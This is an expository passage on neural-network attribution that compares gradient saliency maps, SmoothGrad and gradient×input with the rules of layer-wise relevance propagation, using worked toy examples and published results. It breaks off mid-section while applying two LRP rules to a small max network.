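# Saliency maps and layer-wise relevance propagation: why gradient-only attributions can give less coherent explanations

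## How a prediction becomes a heatmap: gradients and redistributed scores

Saliency maps and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are two methods for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. Both score each input, such as a pixel of an image, a word of a text or a gene in a tissue sample, by how much it mattered to that prediction. The scores form an attribution map, also called a heatmap because it is usually viewed as a coloured picture. Red usually marks inputs that push the output up, and blue marks inputs that hold it down.

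A saliency map scores each input by how much the output would change if that input changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output itself among the inputs, working backward through the network one layer at a time. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied saliency maps to deep image classifiers, and *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP. Advocates of LRP have argued ever since that maps made from the gradient alone give less coherent explanations. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "coherent" means and which of the several versions of LRP is used.

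### Networks, class scores and gradients

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. The result, called the neuron's activation, becomes an input to the following layer. Training sets the weights and biases, and attribution methods use them without changing them.

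The fixed function in most of the networks discussed here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). It leaves a positive total z unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0, so a neuron is either on or off. As long as the same neurons stay on, the whole network behaves like a weighted sum of its inputs. When a neuron switches on or off, the weights in that sum change abruptly, although the output changes continuously.

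An image classifier computes one score per class, also called a logit, and a final softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Attribution methods usually explain the class score and ignore the softmax. One reason is that the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, as Simonyan and colleagues noted when they searched for images that a network would rate as typical of a class. LRP follows the same practice. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies LRP to recordings of how people walk, removes any final softmax before the propagation begins. Saliency maps and LRP therefore explain the same quantity, here written f.

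The partial derivative of f with respect to an input xᵢ, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the class score changes when only that input changes by a tiny amount. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per input. Backpropagation computes it with the chain rule, working back from the output layer by layer. It multiplies the slopes along each connection and adds the results over all the paths that lead to the same neuron. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Developers run this procedure in training to find out how the error depends on the weights. *Propagation-based explanations*, a set of teaching slides by Covert and Lee (2022), describes the small change that turns it into an explanation, which is to differentiate the prediction instead of the error and carry the calculation back to the inputs instead of stopping at the weights.

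One backward pass covers all the inputs, however many there are. Removing inputs one at a time and rerunning the network is much slower. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) mention a removal method that can take hours for a single image.

To get a saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value |∂f/∂xᵢ| for each pixel, using the largest value across the colour channels if the image is in colour. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use the square, (∂f/∂xᵢ)², instead. Both versions discard the sign, so neither can distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their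 comparison for that reason.

A related method, gradient×input, keeps the sign of each derivative and multiplies it by the value of its input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain the product as a first-order estimate of how much of the score would disappear if the input were set to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant. They also found the resulting pictures much better than plain gradients. However, multiplying by the image makes the image itself show up in the map, and Ancona and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of the added sharpness comes from the image and how much from the network.

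### Passing the score backwards

LRP goes through the same layers in the same backward order, but it passes shares of the score along the connections. Bach and colleagues first give the output neuron a relevance equal to f. That neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it. Each of those neurons adds up the portions it receives to get its own relevance, then divides that among the neurons below, and so on down to the inputs. If every neuron passes on exactly what it received, the relevance in each layer adds up to the class score, a property called conservation. Montavon and colleagues compare it to an electrical circuit, where the current that enters must equal the current that leaves.

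None of this determines how large the portions are. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many procedures can satisfy, and the choice of rule for the portions matters a great deal. LRP is therefore a family of methods, and a finding about one member need not hold for another.

### A linear model

The difference between measuring a response and dividing up a score is easiest to see in a model without hidden layers, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient is (w₁, w₂). A decomposition divides f into parts that add up to it, and the obvious one here assigns w₁x₁ to the first input and w₂x₂ to the second.

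Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between a gradient and a decomposition with two investments. Suppose that investing x₁ dollars in the first and x₂ in the second yields a total of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ after ten years. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the final capital is $105,000 + $10,000 = $115,000. By the gradient, (1.05, 10), the second investment is nearly ten times as important. By the decomposition, (105,000, 10,000), the first accounts for 91% of the result. Both rankings are correct. The gradient shows which investment would return more on an additional dollar, while the decomposition shows how much each contributed to the $115,000.

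If the $1,000 is taken away, the gradient for the second investment is still 10, but its contribution is 0. An absent feature can therefore be salient, but it cannot be relevant. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) count this in favour of decomposition because, intuitively, a feature matters to a prediction only if it is present and the classifier reacts to it. Simonyan and colleagues had started from the same linear model and drawn the opposite conclusion, that the size of a weight defines the importance of its pixel. We cannot tell from the arithmetic who is right. For a network that detects cars, Montavon and colleagues distinguish asking what would make an image more or less of a car from asking what makes it a car at all. Gradients address the first question and decomposition addresses the second.

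A weakness of this decomposition is that its scores depend on what zero means in the input. If black has the value 0, gradient×input gives a black pixel a score of zero, even where the network recognises a black shape. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that zero is a natural reference for many images, where dark pixels are often empty background. They add that after the common step of subtracting the average from each input, zero means "average" instead of "absent". The scores then explain a departure from the average case.

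Their experiment also measures how much the two kinds of score differ in a trained network. They trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation toy model of chaotic weather, and computed the scores of several methods at 500 states of the system. With signs kept, gradients had almost no correlation with gradient×input or LRP (−0.08 to 0.02). With signs dropped, the correlation rose to at most 0.35. Gradient×input and two of the three LRP variants correlated at 0.95. Multiplying the gradient by the input therefore produced a score much closer to LRP than to the gradient itself. The system has only three inputs, though, so the exact figures may not carry over to images.

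### A network small enough to check by hand

Linear models cannot show what happens when neurons switch on and off. For that, Montavon and colleagues use a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons:

f = max(0, 0.5·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 0.5·max(0, x₂ − x₁) + 0.5·max(0, x₁ + x₂))

For non-negative inputs, the network returns the larger of the two, max(x₁, x₂). At (3, 2), the hidden neurons have activations 1, 0 and 5, and the output is 0.5 + 0 + 2.5 = 3.

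Only the two neurons that are on contribute to the gradient. Raising x₁ raises both of them, so the slope of the output with respect to x₁ is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Raising x₂ lowers the first neuron and raises the third, and the two effects cancel. The gradient is therefore (1, 0), and gradient×input is (3, 0).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output | Gradient | Gradient×input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
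| (3, 2.99) | 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (3, 3.01) | 3.01 | (0, 1) | (0, 3.01) |
| (2, 3) | 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |

The input and the output hardly change between the second and third rows, yet all the importance moves from x₁ to x₂. The shift happens on the line x₁ = x₂, where one hidden neuron switches off and another switches on.

A method that redistributes the score starts at the output neuron, which received 0.5 from the first hidden neuron, nothing from the second and 2.5 from the third, and it can divide the score of 3 among them in those amounts. The 2.5 is easy to divide between x₁ and x₂ because both contributed positively to it. The 0.5 is harder to divide because it comes from a neuron that computed 3 − 2, where x₂ lowered the total. A method can give x₂ a negative share for this, or no share at all. LRP rules differ on this point, and the choice of rule determines whether x₂ ends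 up with nothing, as it does with the gradient, or with some credit for a value that did pass through the network.

### Four meanings of "coherent"

People who call one map more coherent than another may mean that its scores add up to the network's output. In LRP this property is called conservation and applies to every layer. When it is required only of the inputs, it is usually called completeness. On the small network, gradient×input is complete because its scores add up to the output, 3 + 0 = 3. The plain gradient's scores add up to 1 + 0 = 1, and in general there is no reason why they should equal the output. The squared derivatives add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures the function's steepness at that point and not its output.

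They may also mean that the maps change smoothly. Montavon and colleagues call this continuity, meaning that nearly identical inputs with nearly identical predictions should get nearly identical maps. They measure it by the largest change in the map relative to the change in the input. Between (3, 2.99) and (3, 3.01), the gradient's entries change by 2 in total while the input moves by 0.02, a ratio of 100. Closer pairs of points make the ratio arbitrarily large.

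The complaint is often about noise, the immediately visible speckle of high and low scores on neighbouring pixels. Noise is variation between pixels within one map, whereas continuity compares the maps of two inputs.

Or they may mean that a map is true to the network, which the literature calls faithfulness or correctness. This is the hardest of the four to establish because there is no known correct map to compare against. Every measurement therefore relies on some test, such as deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest and recording how fast the class score falls. Judging a map by eye is a poor substitute for such tests. Montavon and colleagues describe an older type of image classifier that recognised horses largely by a copyright tag that appeared on many horse photographs. A heatmap highlighting the tag would look wrong to a viewer, even though it correctly showed what the classifier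 was using. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) warn against confusing plausible explanations with correct ones. They reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

Coherence has other meanings that are not used here. In *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023), it means fit with what the user already knows or believes, and in *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, it means agreement between different explanation methods.

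A method can have one of the four properties and lack another. For example, a map could give every input an equal share of the score, which is (1.5, 1.5) at the point (3, 2). These shares add up to the score, change as smoothly as it does and have no speckle, but they contain no information about which input the network used. Bach and colleagues warn of a less obvious case. If two inputs contribute 5 and −2 to a linear score of 3, a method might divide the 3 in proportion to the sizes 5 and 2, ignoring the signs. The shares, about 2.14 and 0.86, add up to 3, but the second input gets a positive share even though it reduced the score.

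Conserving the score does not guarantee a smooth map, even within LRP. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) prove in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* that the simplest LRP rule conserves the score but is discontinuous where a ReLU neuron switches on or off, while a rule that counts only positive contributions stays continuous there. On VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, a tiny random change to the input changed the simplest rule's map by 1.5%, compared with 0.06 to 0.11% for the other rules they tried.

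### Three positions

Defenders of the gradient hold that a map should show how the network's output responds to changes in its input, which calculus defines exactly without any choice of rule. Defenders of redistribution, among them Bach and colleagues and Samek and colleagues, hold that an explanation should account for the whole score, input by input. A third view is that a map should depend only on the function, so two networks that return the same output for every input should get the same map, however their neurons are connected. This requirement is called implementation invariance. According to *Robust Explainability* (2021), it is one of two requirements that shaped the design of integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. LRP does not meet it in general, because it redistributes the score along the network's connections,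 and the same function can be built with different connections. For example, max(x₁, x₂) can also be computed as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

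## The case for the gradient: it reports what the network responds to

The argument for the plain gradient starts from what a derivative is. A small change δ to an input x moves the class score as follows:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) · δᵢ

In a ReLU network, the gradient predicts the effect of a change in the input exactly, until the change switches a neuron on or off. It depends only on the trained network and the input, so nobody has to choose a propagation rule or a reference input. It is also easy to check. For example, a small network that computes max(x₁, x₂) has the gradient (1, 0) at (3, 2). Raising x₁ to 3.1 raises the output from 3 to 3.1, and raising x₂ to 2.1 leaves it at 3, as the gradient predicts. An input's share of the score cannot be checked this way, because it does not predict the result of any particular change.

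This matters to people who want to act on a map. A loan applicant, for example, may want to know whether a higher credit score would lower the predicted risk of default. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who sees only the attribution map and must decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature near the given input. They prove that for many methods the user cannot, in general, do better than random guessing. The proof covers every method that is complete and that scores each input separately when the function is a sum of separate functions of the inputs. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. The result holds for any class of models flexible enough to include ordinary ReLU networks.

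The problem appears even in a function of one input. The function f(x) = x(10 − x) gives a score of 16 at x = 8, so any method whose attributions add up to f, including LRP when it conserves the score, must give the input all 16. Increasing x to 9 lowers the score to 9, although a reader might take the positive attribution to mean that a larger x would raise it. The gradient at x = 8 is −6, which correctly shows that the score falls as x increases. However, the gradient is only reliable for small changes in x. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs.

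### From molecules to photographs

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed the gradient as an explanation for classifiers in general. For two classes, their "explanation vector" is the gradient of the positive class's probability. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability. When the model supplies this probability itself, they write, the explanation "follows the given model precisely by definition". One of them, Klaus-Robert Müller, later co-wrote the paper that introduced LRP.

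In their main experiment, they trained a classifier to predict whether chemicals cause mutations, using 2,000 compounds described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. They then computed gradients for another 4,512 compounds. Of ten substructures that chemists already knew to promote mutations, nine had positive gradients, and the tenth appeared in very few of the compounds. All five substructures known to have a protective effect had negative gradients. Epoxides usually raised the predicted probability of causing mutations, but in steroids their gradients were just below zero. Toxicologists had known since 1983 that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have hidden this difference.

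Baehrens and colleagues also describe when the method fails. Suppose three clusters of points lie in a row and the middle one belongs to a different class from the other two. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at that cluster's centre, so the gradient there is zero, even though position along the row decides the class. Second derivatives can still identify the direction that matters, unless the probability is flat throughout the region, which makes them zero as well.

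Simonyan and colleagues applied the gradient to a deep network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They justified it with the first-order approximation above. If the score behaves like a weighted sum near the image, the derivatives are the weights. They expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to lie on the object.

They tested this expectation in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where entrants had to draw a box around the object in each photograph. They used pixels in the top 5% of the saliency map as examples of the object's colours and those in the bottom 30% as examples of the background. A standard segmentation program then separated the two by colour, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground. The error rate was 46.4%, counting an image as correct if any of five guesses was right, while the winner's was 29.9%. Simonyan and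 colleagues had done worse the year before, at 50.0%, with a system trained on hand-drawn boxes, whereas the new one was trained only on class labels. So the maps contain information about where the object is. The segmentation step was still needed because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

### Averaging over noise

Saliency maps of photographs are speckled, and researchers disagree about whether the network or the method is to blame. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2019) reports nonzero gradients on a patch of random pixels that carried no information about the class. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the derivative may fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. If so, its average over similar images is more informative than its value at a single image.

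SmoothGrad computes that average. It makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes the gradient for every copy and takes the mean:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues got good results with σ at 10 to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values. They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies, so the method takes around 50 backward passes instead of one.

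The gradient of the network for max(x₁, x₂) jumps from (1, 0) at (3, 2.99) to (0, 1) at (3, 3.01), and SmoothGrad's averaging makes this change much smaller. With σ = 0.1, x₁ is the larger input in about 53% of the noisy copies of the first point, so SmoothGrad gives roughly (0.53, 0.47) there and (0.47, 0.53) at the second point. At (3, 2), far from the line where the inputs are equal, SmoothGrad still gives (1, 0).

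SmoothGrad is still a gradient method, because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the averaged score. It describes how the network responds over a neighbourhood instead of at a point. However, the user has to choose the noise level, which sets the size of the neighbourhood, and Smilkov and colleagues found that the best level varies from image to image. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows more generally that eight methods, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, all approximate the network locally with a simpler function and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. It also proves that no method is best for every neighbourhood. Noise can push pixels outside the valid range, where the network has no training data. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such samples.

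Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye. In 200 randomly chosen images, they found SmoothGrad consistently more "visually coherent" than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, by which they meant that the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. This supports a claim about noise but is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a network may well use the background.

### Shifting the input

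*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) makes one of the best arguments for the gradient view. The model f = 2x outputs 6 at x = 3. Adding 10 to every input and adjusting the bias to compensate gives f′ = 2x′ − 20. The same case now has x′ = 13, and the output is still 6. The gradient is 2 in both models, but the weight times the input rises from 6 to 26, even though the output for every case is unchanged.

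They ran the same test on two versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The first took pixel values from 0 to 1. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first-layer biases to compensate, so both networks had the same weights, made the same predictions and were 98.3% accurate. The gradient maps were identical for the two networks, but the maps from gradient×input, integrated gradients with an all-zero reference, and LRP-0, the simplest LRP rule, were different. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it averaged did.

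The usual answer is that a contribution only makes sense relative to a reference point, which should move with the data. The contribution is then 2(x − x₀) rather than the weight times the value, where x₀ stands for "absent". If x₀ was 0 before the shift, it is 10 afterwards, and the contribution is still 2(13 − 10) = 6. Kindermans and colleagues took "black" to be the lowest value in the shifted data, so their black reference image moved with the data and integrated gradients passed the digit test.

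That choice stopped working when the shift varied from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues added a faint drawing of a cat to every image and again adjusted the biases so that the predictions stayed the same. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient×input, LRP and integrated gradients, even with the black reference. Only the maps from PatternAttribution, a method that derives its reference from the statistics of the data, did not change. Anyone who knows about the shift can correct the reference, or undo the shift by normalising the data first. But the network itself does not determine which reference is right, and the gradient works without one.

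The test favours the gradient in one respect, because it covers only shifts of the input, and the gradient also changes when the input is rescaled. If someone records the input of f = 2x in units one tenth the size, the value 3 becomes 30 and the model becomes f = 0.2x′. The gradient falls from 2 to 0.2, while the weight times the value stays at 6. This hardly matters for pixels that share one scale, but it can reverse the ranking of features in a table that mixes ages with incomes.

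### Shifting the class scores

A more basic objection applies to the class score itself. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the softmax ignores anything that all the class scores have in common. The probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every class score multiplies each exponential in the softmax by exp(g), which cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The probabilities therefore stay the same for every input, and so does the training error. But the gradient of each class score changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, where g can be any function.

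For example, suppose a classifier has three inputs and two class scores, 2x₁ and x₂. At (1, 1, 1) the scores are 2 and 1, so the first class has a probability of 73%. The gradient of its score is (2, 0, 0). Adding 50x₃ to both scores makes them 52 and 51. The probability is still 73%, but the gradient is now (2, 0, 50), so the saliency map highlights x₃, which has no effect on any prediction.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, a standard image classifier, by adding a multiple of the activity in the upper left corner of its last pooling layer to all the class scores. They then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients of the class score at a late layer. The highlighted area moved to the upper left corner, whatever the photograph showed. The added term has no effect on the error, so further training would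 not remove it. Lerma and Lucas think something similar could also arise by accident in ordinary training, but they demonstrated only deliberate tampering.

Class-score gradients look sensible in ordinary networks, which is puzzling if they can take any value. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier also contains an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients describe this model. To test this, they trained networks with an extra term that either improved the implicit model or made it worse. The gradients became better at identifying unimportant pixels when the implicit model improved, and worse when it declined. They conclude that people who want to understand a classifier's decisions should avoid class-score gradients.

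A less drastic response is to explain something that the softmax does not ignore. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work through the case of the probability, whose gradient is

∇pᵢ = pᵢ (∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ)

Adding ∇g to every class-score gradient changes the bracket by ∇g − Σⱼ pⱼ∇g, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. Baehrens and colleagues used the probability from the start, so the objection does not affect their version. Simonyan and colleagues chose the class score because it leaves out the other classes, but this omission exposes it to an arbitrary shift.

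A drawback of using the probability is that its gradient nearly vanishes for the most confident predictions. *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019) notes that with two classes this gradient is p₁(1 − p₁)(∇f₁ − ∇f₂). The factor p₁(1 − p₁) is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.001 when it is 99.9% sure. The difference between the two class scores, f₁ − f₂, avoids this because its gradient doesn't include that factor. The common function g also cancels, so in the example the gradient is (2, −1, 0) with or without the added term. With a thousand classes, someone has to decide which one to compare against. A map showing why the network preferred a zebra to an elephant might look quite different from one comparing the zebra with a horse.

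Neither choice protects against another construction by Srinivas and Fleuret, which adds a tiny, rapid ripple to the function. A ripple of height 0.001 that oscillates fast enough can change the slope by 10. The ripple does change the function, so the gradient is correct, but it is useless as a guide to anything beyond the nearest ripple. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind for tabular data in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could classify other cases more than the prediction alone does. The gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, but it becomes informative if the user also knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small enough. An exact gradient is therefore most useful to someone who also has a guarantee that the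 network is smooth.

### Whether the objection reaches LRP

LRP also starts from the class score, so the shift affects it too. Ancona and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks LRP-ε gives the same map as gradient×input, provided that ε is negligible and the bias can absorb a share of the relevance. Under these conditions, whatever changes the gradient also changes the LRP map. In the three-input example, LRP assigns the entire score of 2 to x₁ before the shift. After the shift, the score is 52, and LRP assigns 50 of it to x₃. The positive-only rule gives the same results because every contribution is positive. Both maps conserve the score, but the same predictions are compatible with scores of 2 and 52, so it is unclear why an explanation should account for the score exactly.

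The remedies are also similar. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) starts LRP from the derivatives of the target's probability with respect to the class scores, so the target class begins with positive relevance and the other classes with negative relevance. This does not fully remove the effect of the shift, because LRP still distributes relevance in proportion to contributions that include the added term. In the example, x₁ would receive about 0.20 before the shift and 0.008 after it. If the added term feeds both class scores equally, LRP can remove its effect by starting from an extra output neuron that subtracts one score from the other, because the term's two weights cancel before any relevance reaches it.

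Comparing classes also helps with untampered networks. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) found that ordinary LRP produced the same map for both classes, highlighting both animals. A contrastive version of LRP highlighted only the zebra when the target class was "zebra".

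## The case for redistribution: an explanation should account for the score

LRP's developers accept that the gradient correctly describes how a network responds to small changes, but they object that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know something else. Montavon and colleagues think it is more basic to ask what makes an image a car at all than what would make it more or less of one, and they try to answer the first question by explaining the class score itself.

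A saliency map does divide a quantity among the pixels, but that quantity is not the class score. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, work out what it is by taking a small step away from the image in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If δ is a small number that sets the length of the step, the score falls by about

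δ · Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² = δ · ‖∇f‖²

Each squared derivative is therefore one pixel's share of a very small drop in the score, and the rest of the score stays unexplained. For example, the network that computes max(x₁, x₂) has gradient (1, 0) at (3, 2), so a step with δ = 0.01 lowers its output from 3 to 2.99. The squared gradient explains only the drop of 0.01.

Bach and colleagues also want an explanation to show what separates the image from one about which the classifier is undecided. They assume that the classifier reports an object whenever its output is above zero, so an output of zero means that it is undecided. The gradient at the image need not point towards the nearest undecided image, and following it can end at a local low point where the classifier still detects the object. This argument is stronger for a classifier with one output than for one with a thousand classes, where the softmax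 only compares scores with each other and a score of 0 for "car" does not mean that the network is undecided about cars.

Redistribution and gradient methods also differ in what the sign of a score means. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues want a positive score to mark a feature that supports the prediction and a negative score to mark one that contradicts it. An input of −3 with a weight of 2 contributes −6, so it counts against the class, but its derivative is +2. The derivative correctly shows that raising the input would raise the class score, but it doesn't measure the evidence the input provides. A saliency map also discards the derivative's sign.

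Bach and colleagues illustrate signed evidence with a classifier trained to detect polygons in simple drawings. In their example image, pixels near polygons received positive scores, pixels near circles received weakly negative ones, and empty areas stayed close to zero. The classifier was an older type that counts local image features, and they applied LRP to it as well as to neural networks.

### From one neuron to the whole network

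Bach and colleagues write Rᵢ←ⱼ for the relevance that neuron j passes to neuron i in the layer below. They impose two conditions:

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ  and  Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

These conditions are enough to conserve the class score across the whole network. The amounts passed between two layers add up to the upper layer's relevance when grouped by sender and to the lower layer's relevance when grouped by receiver, so every layer has the same total.

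Neither condition involves a derivative. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so backpropagation passes no gradient through it. LRP can still divide the neuron's relevance among its inputs, because it needs only how much each input contributed. Bach and colleagues call LRP the more general principle for this reason.

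Conservation rules out very little, however. Montavon and colleagues point out in the deep Taylor paper that a method that assigned the whole score to the first pixel of every image would also conserve it. Bach and colleagues suggest a further constraint, which their formulas obey. If a neuron has a positive total and positive relevance, an input that contributes more to it should not receive a smaller share than one that contributes less.

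### Rules for dividing a neuron's relevance

Let zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ be the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, which is its activation times the weight of the connection. Let zⱼ be the sum of all these contributions plus the bias. The simplest rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The bias also receives a share of the relevance. If a neuron receives 5 from its only input and has a bias of −2, its total is 3. If its relevance is also 3, LRP-0 assigns 5 to the input and −2 to the bias. The input scores then sum to the class score only if we add the biases' shares or distribute them among the inputs.

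LRP-0 can run into trouble when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 received contributions of 10 and −9.9, its total is 0.1 and the shares are 100 and −99. They still add up to 1, but they are enormous compared with the relevance they divide. LRP-ε limits them by adding a small positive number ε to the size of the total:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

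With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to 50 and −49.5. They add up to 0.5, so half of the relevance has disappeared. Bach and colleagues note that a very large ε absorbs all of the relevance.

The activation function affects how unstable the division is. In a ReLU network that uses LRP-0 throughout, a neuron whose total is close to zero also has an activation close to zero, so it has little relevance to divide. Sigmoid and softplus neurons output a clearly positive number even when their total is zero. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to give meaningful maps for networks built from such neurons, because the scores were concentrated on a few inputs.

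LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately, so they cannot cancel in the denominator. With a superscript + or − for the positive or negative part, the rule is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

The user chooses β, which sets how much weight negative evidence gets. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only (z⁺) rule, which ignores negative contributions. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early deep image classifier, while the positive-only rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

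LRP-γ, introduced in a 2019 overview of LRP, lies between LRP-0 and the positive-only rule. It enlarges positive contributions by a factor of 1 + γ before dividing:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / Σᵢ (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

With γ = 0, this rule is LRP-0, and as γ grows, it approaches the positive-only rule. The table compares the rules on a neuron that has no bias, receives contributions of 5 and −2, and has a relevance of 3.

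| Rule | Share of the input that contributed 5 | Share of the input that contributed −2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| LRP-ε (ε = 1) | 3.75 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = 1) | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| LRP-γ (γ = 1) | 3.75 | −0.75 | 3 |
| Positive-only | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Pixels need a rule of their own. Unlike ReLU activations, they can be negative after preprocessing, and a dark pixel may matter as much as a bright one. If pixel i always lies between lᵢ and hᵢ, with lᵢ ≤ 0 ≤ hᵢ, the deep Taylor paper divides relevance in proportion to

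xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻

For a positive weight, this is the weight times the pixel's distance above its lowest possible value, and for a negative weight, it is the size of the weight times the pixel's distance below its highest possible value, so it is never negative. Gradient×input always gives a pixel of value 0 a score of zero, but the pixel rule can give it relevance if a neuron has a negative weight there and so responds to darkness. For inputs without a fixed range, the same paper divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

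In practice people mix the rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies LRP-ε, with ε = 1, to the last layer of a network that classifies tissue images, and LRP-αβ to the convolutional layers below it. To apply the positive-only rule, a program copies a layer, sets its negative weights and its biases to zero, and runs it forward to get the totals. It then divides the relevance by these totals, sends the result backward through the copied layer and multiplies it by the activations. Doing this for the whole network takes about as long as one ordinary backward pass.

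The wide choice of rules complicates comparisons between LRP and the gradient. By default, Montavon and colleagues recommend the positive-only rule in the hidden layers and the pixel rule at the input. If the maps are unsatisfactory, they suggest trying more rules and using a removal test to keep the one whose top-ranked inputs lower the class score fastest when deleted. This is a sensible way to get a good map, but someone who selects a rule this way cannot then cite the same test as independent evidence that LRP is better than the gradient.

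For LRP, they also advise choosing a network with few fully connected layers, in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer, because LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons there. The network's biases should be zero or negative. Computing the gradient doesn't require either property.

### Two rules on the same small network

The network for max(x₁, x₂) shows how much the choice of rule matters. At (3, 2), both contributions are positive, so LRP-0 and the positive-only rule both divide the score of 3 into 0.5 for the hidden neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ and 2.5 for the one that computes x₁ + x₂.

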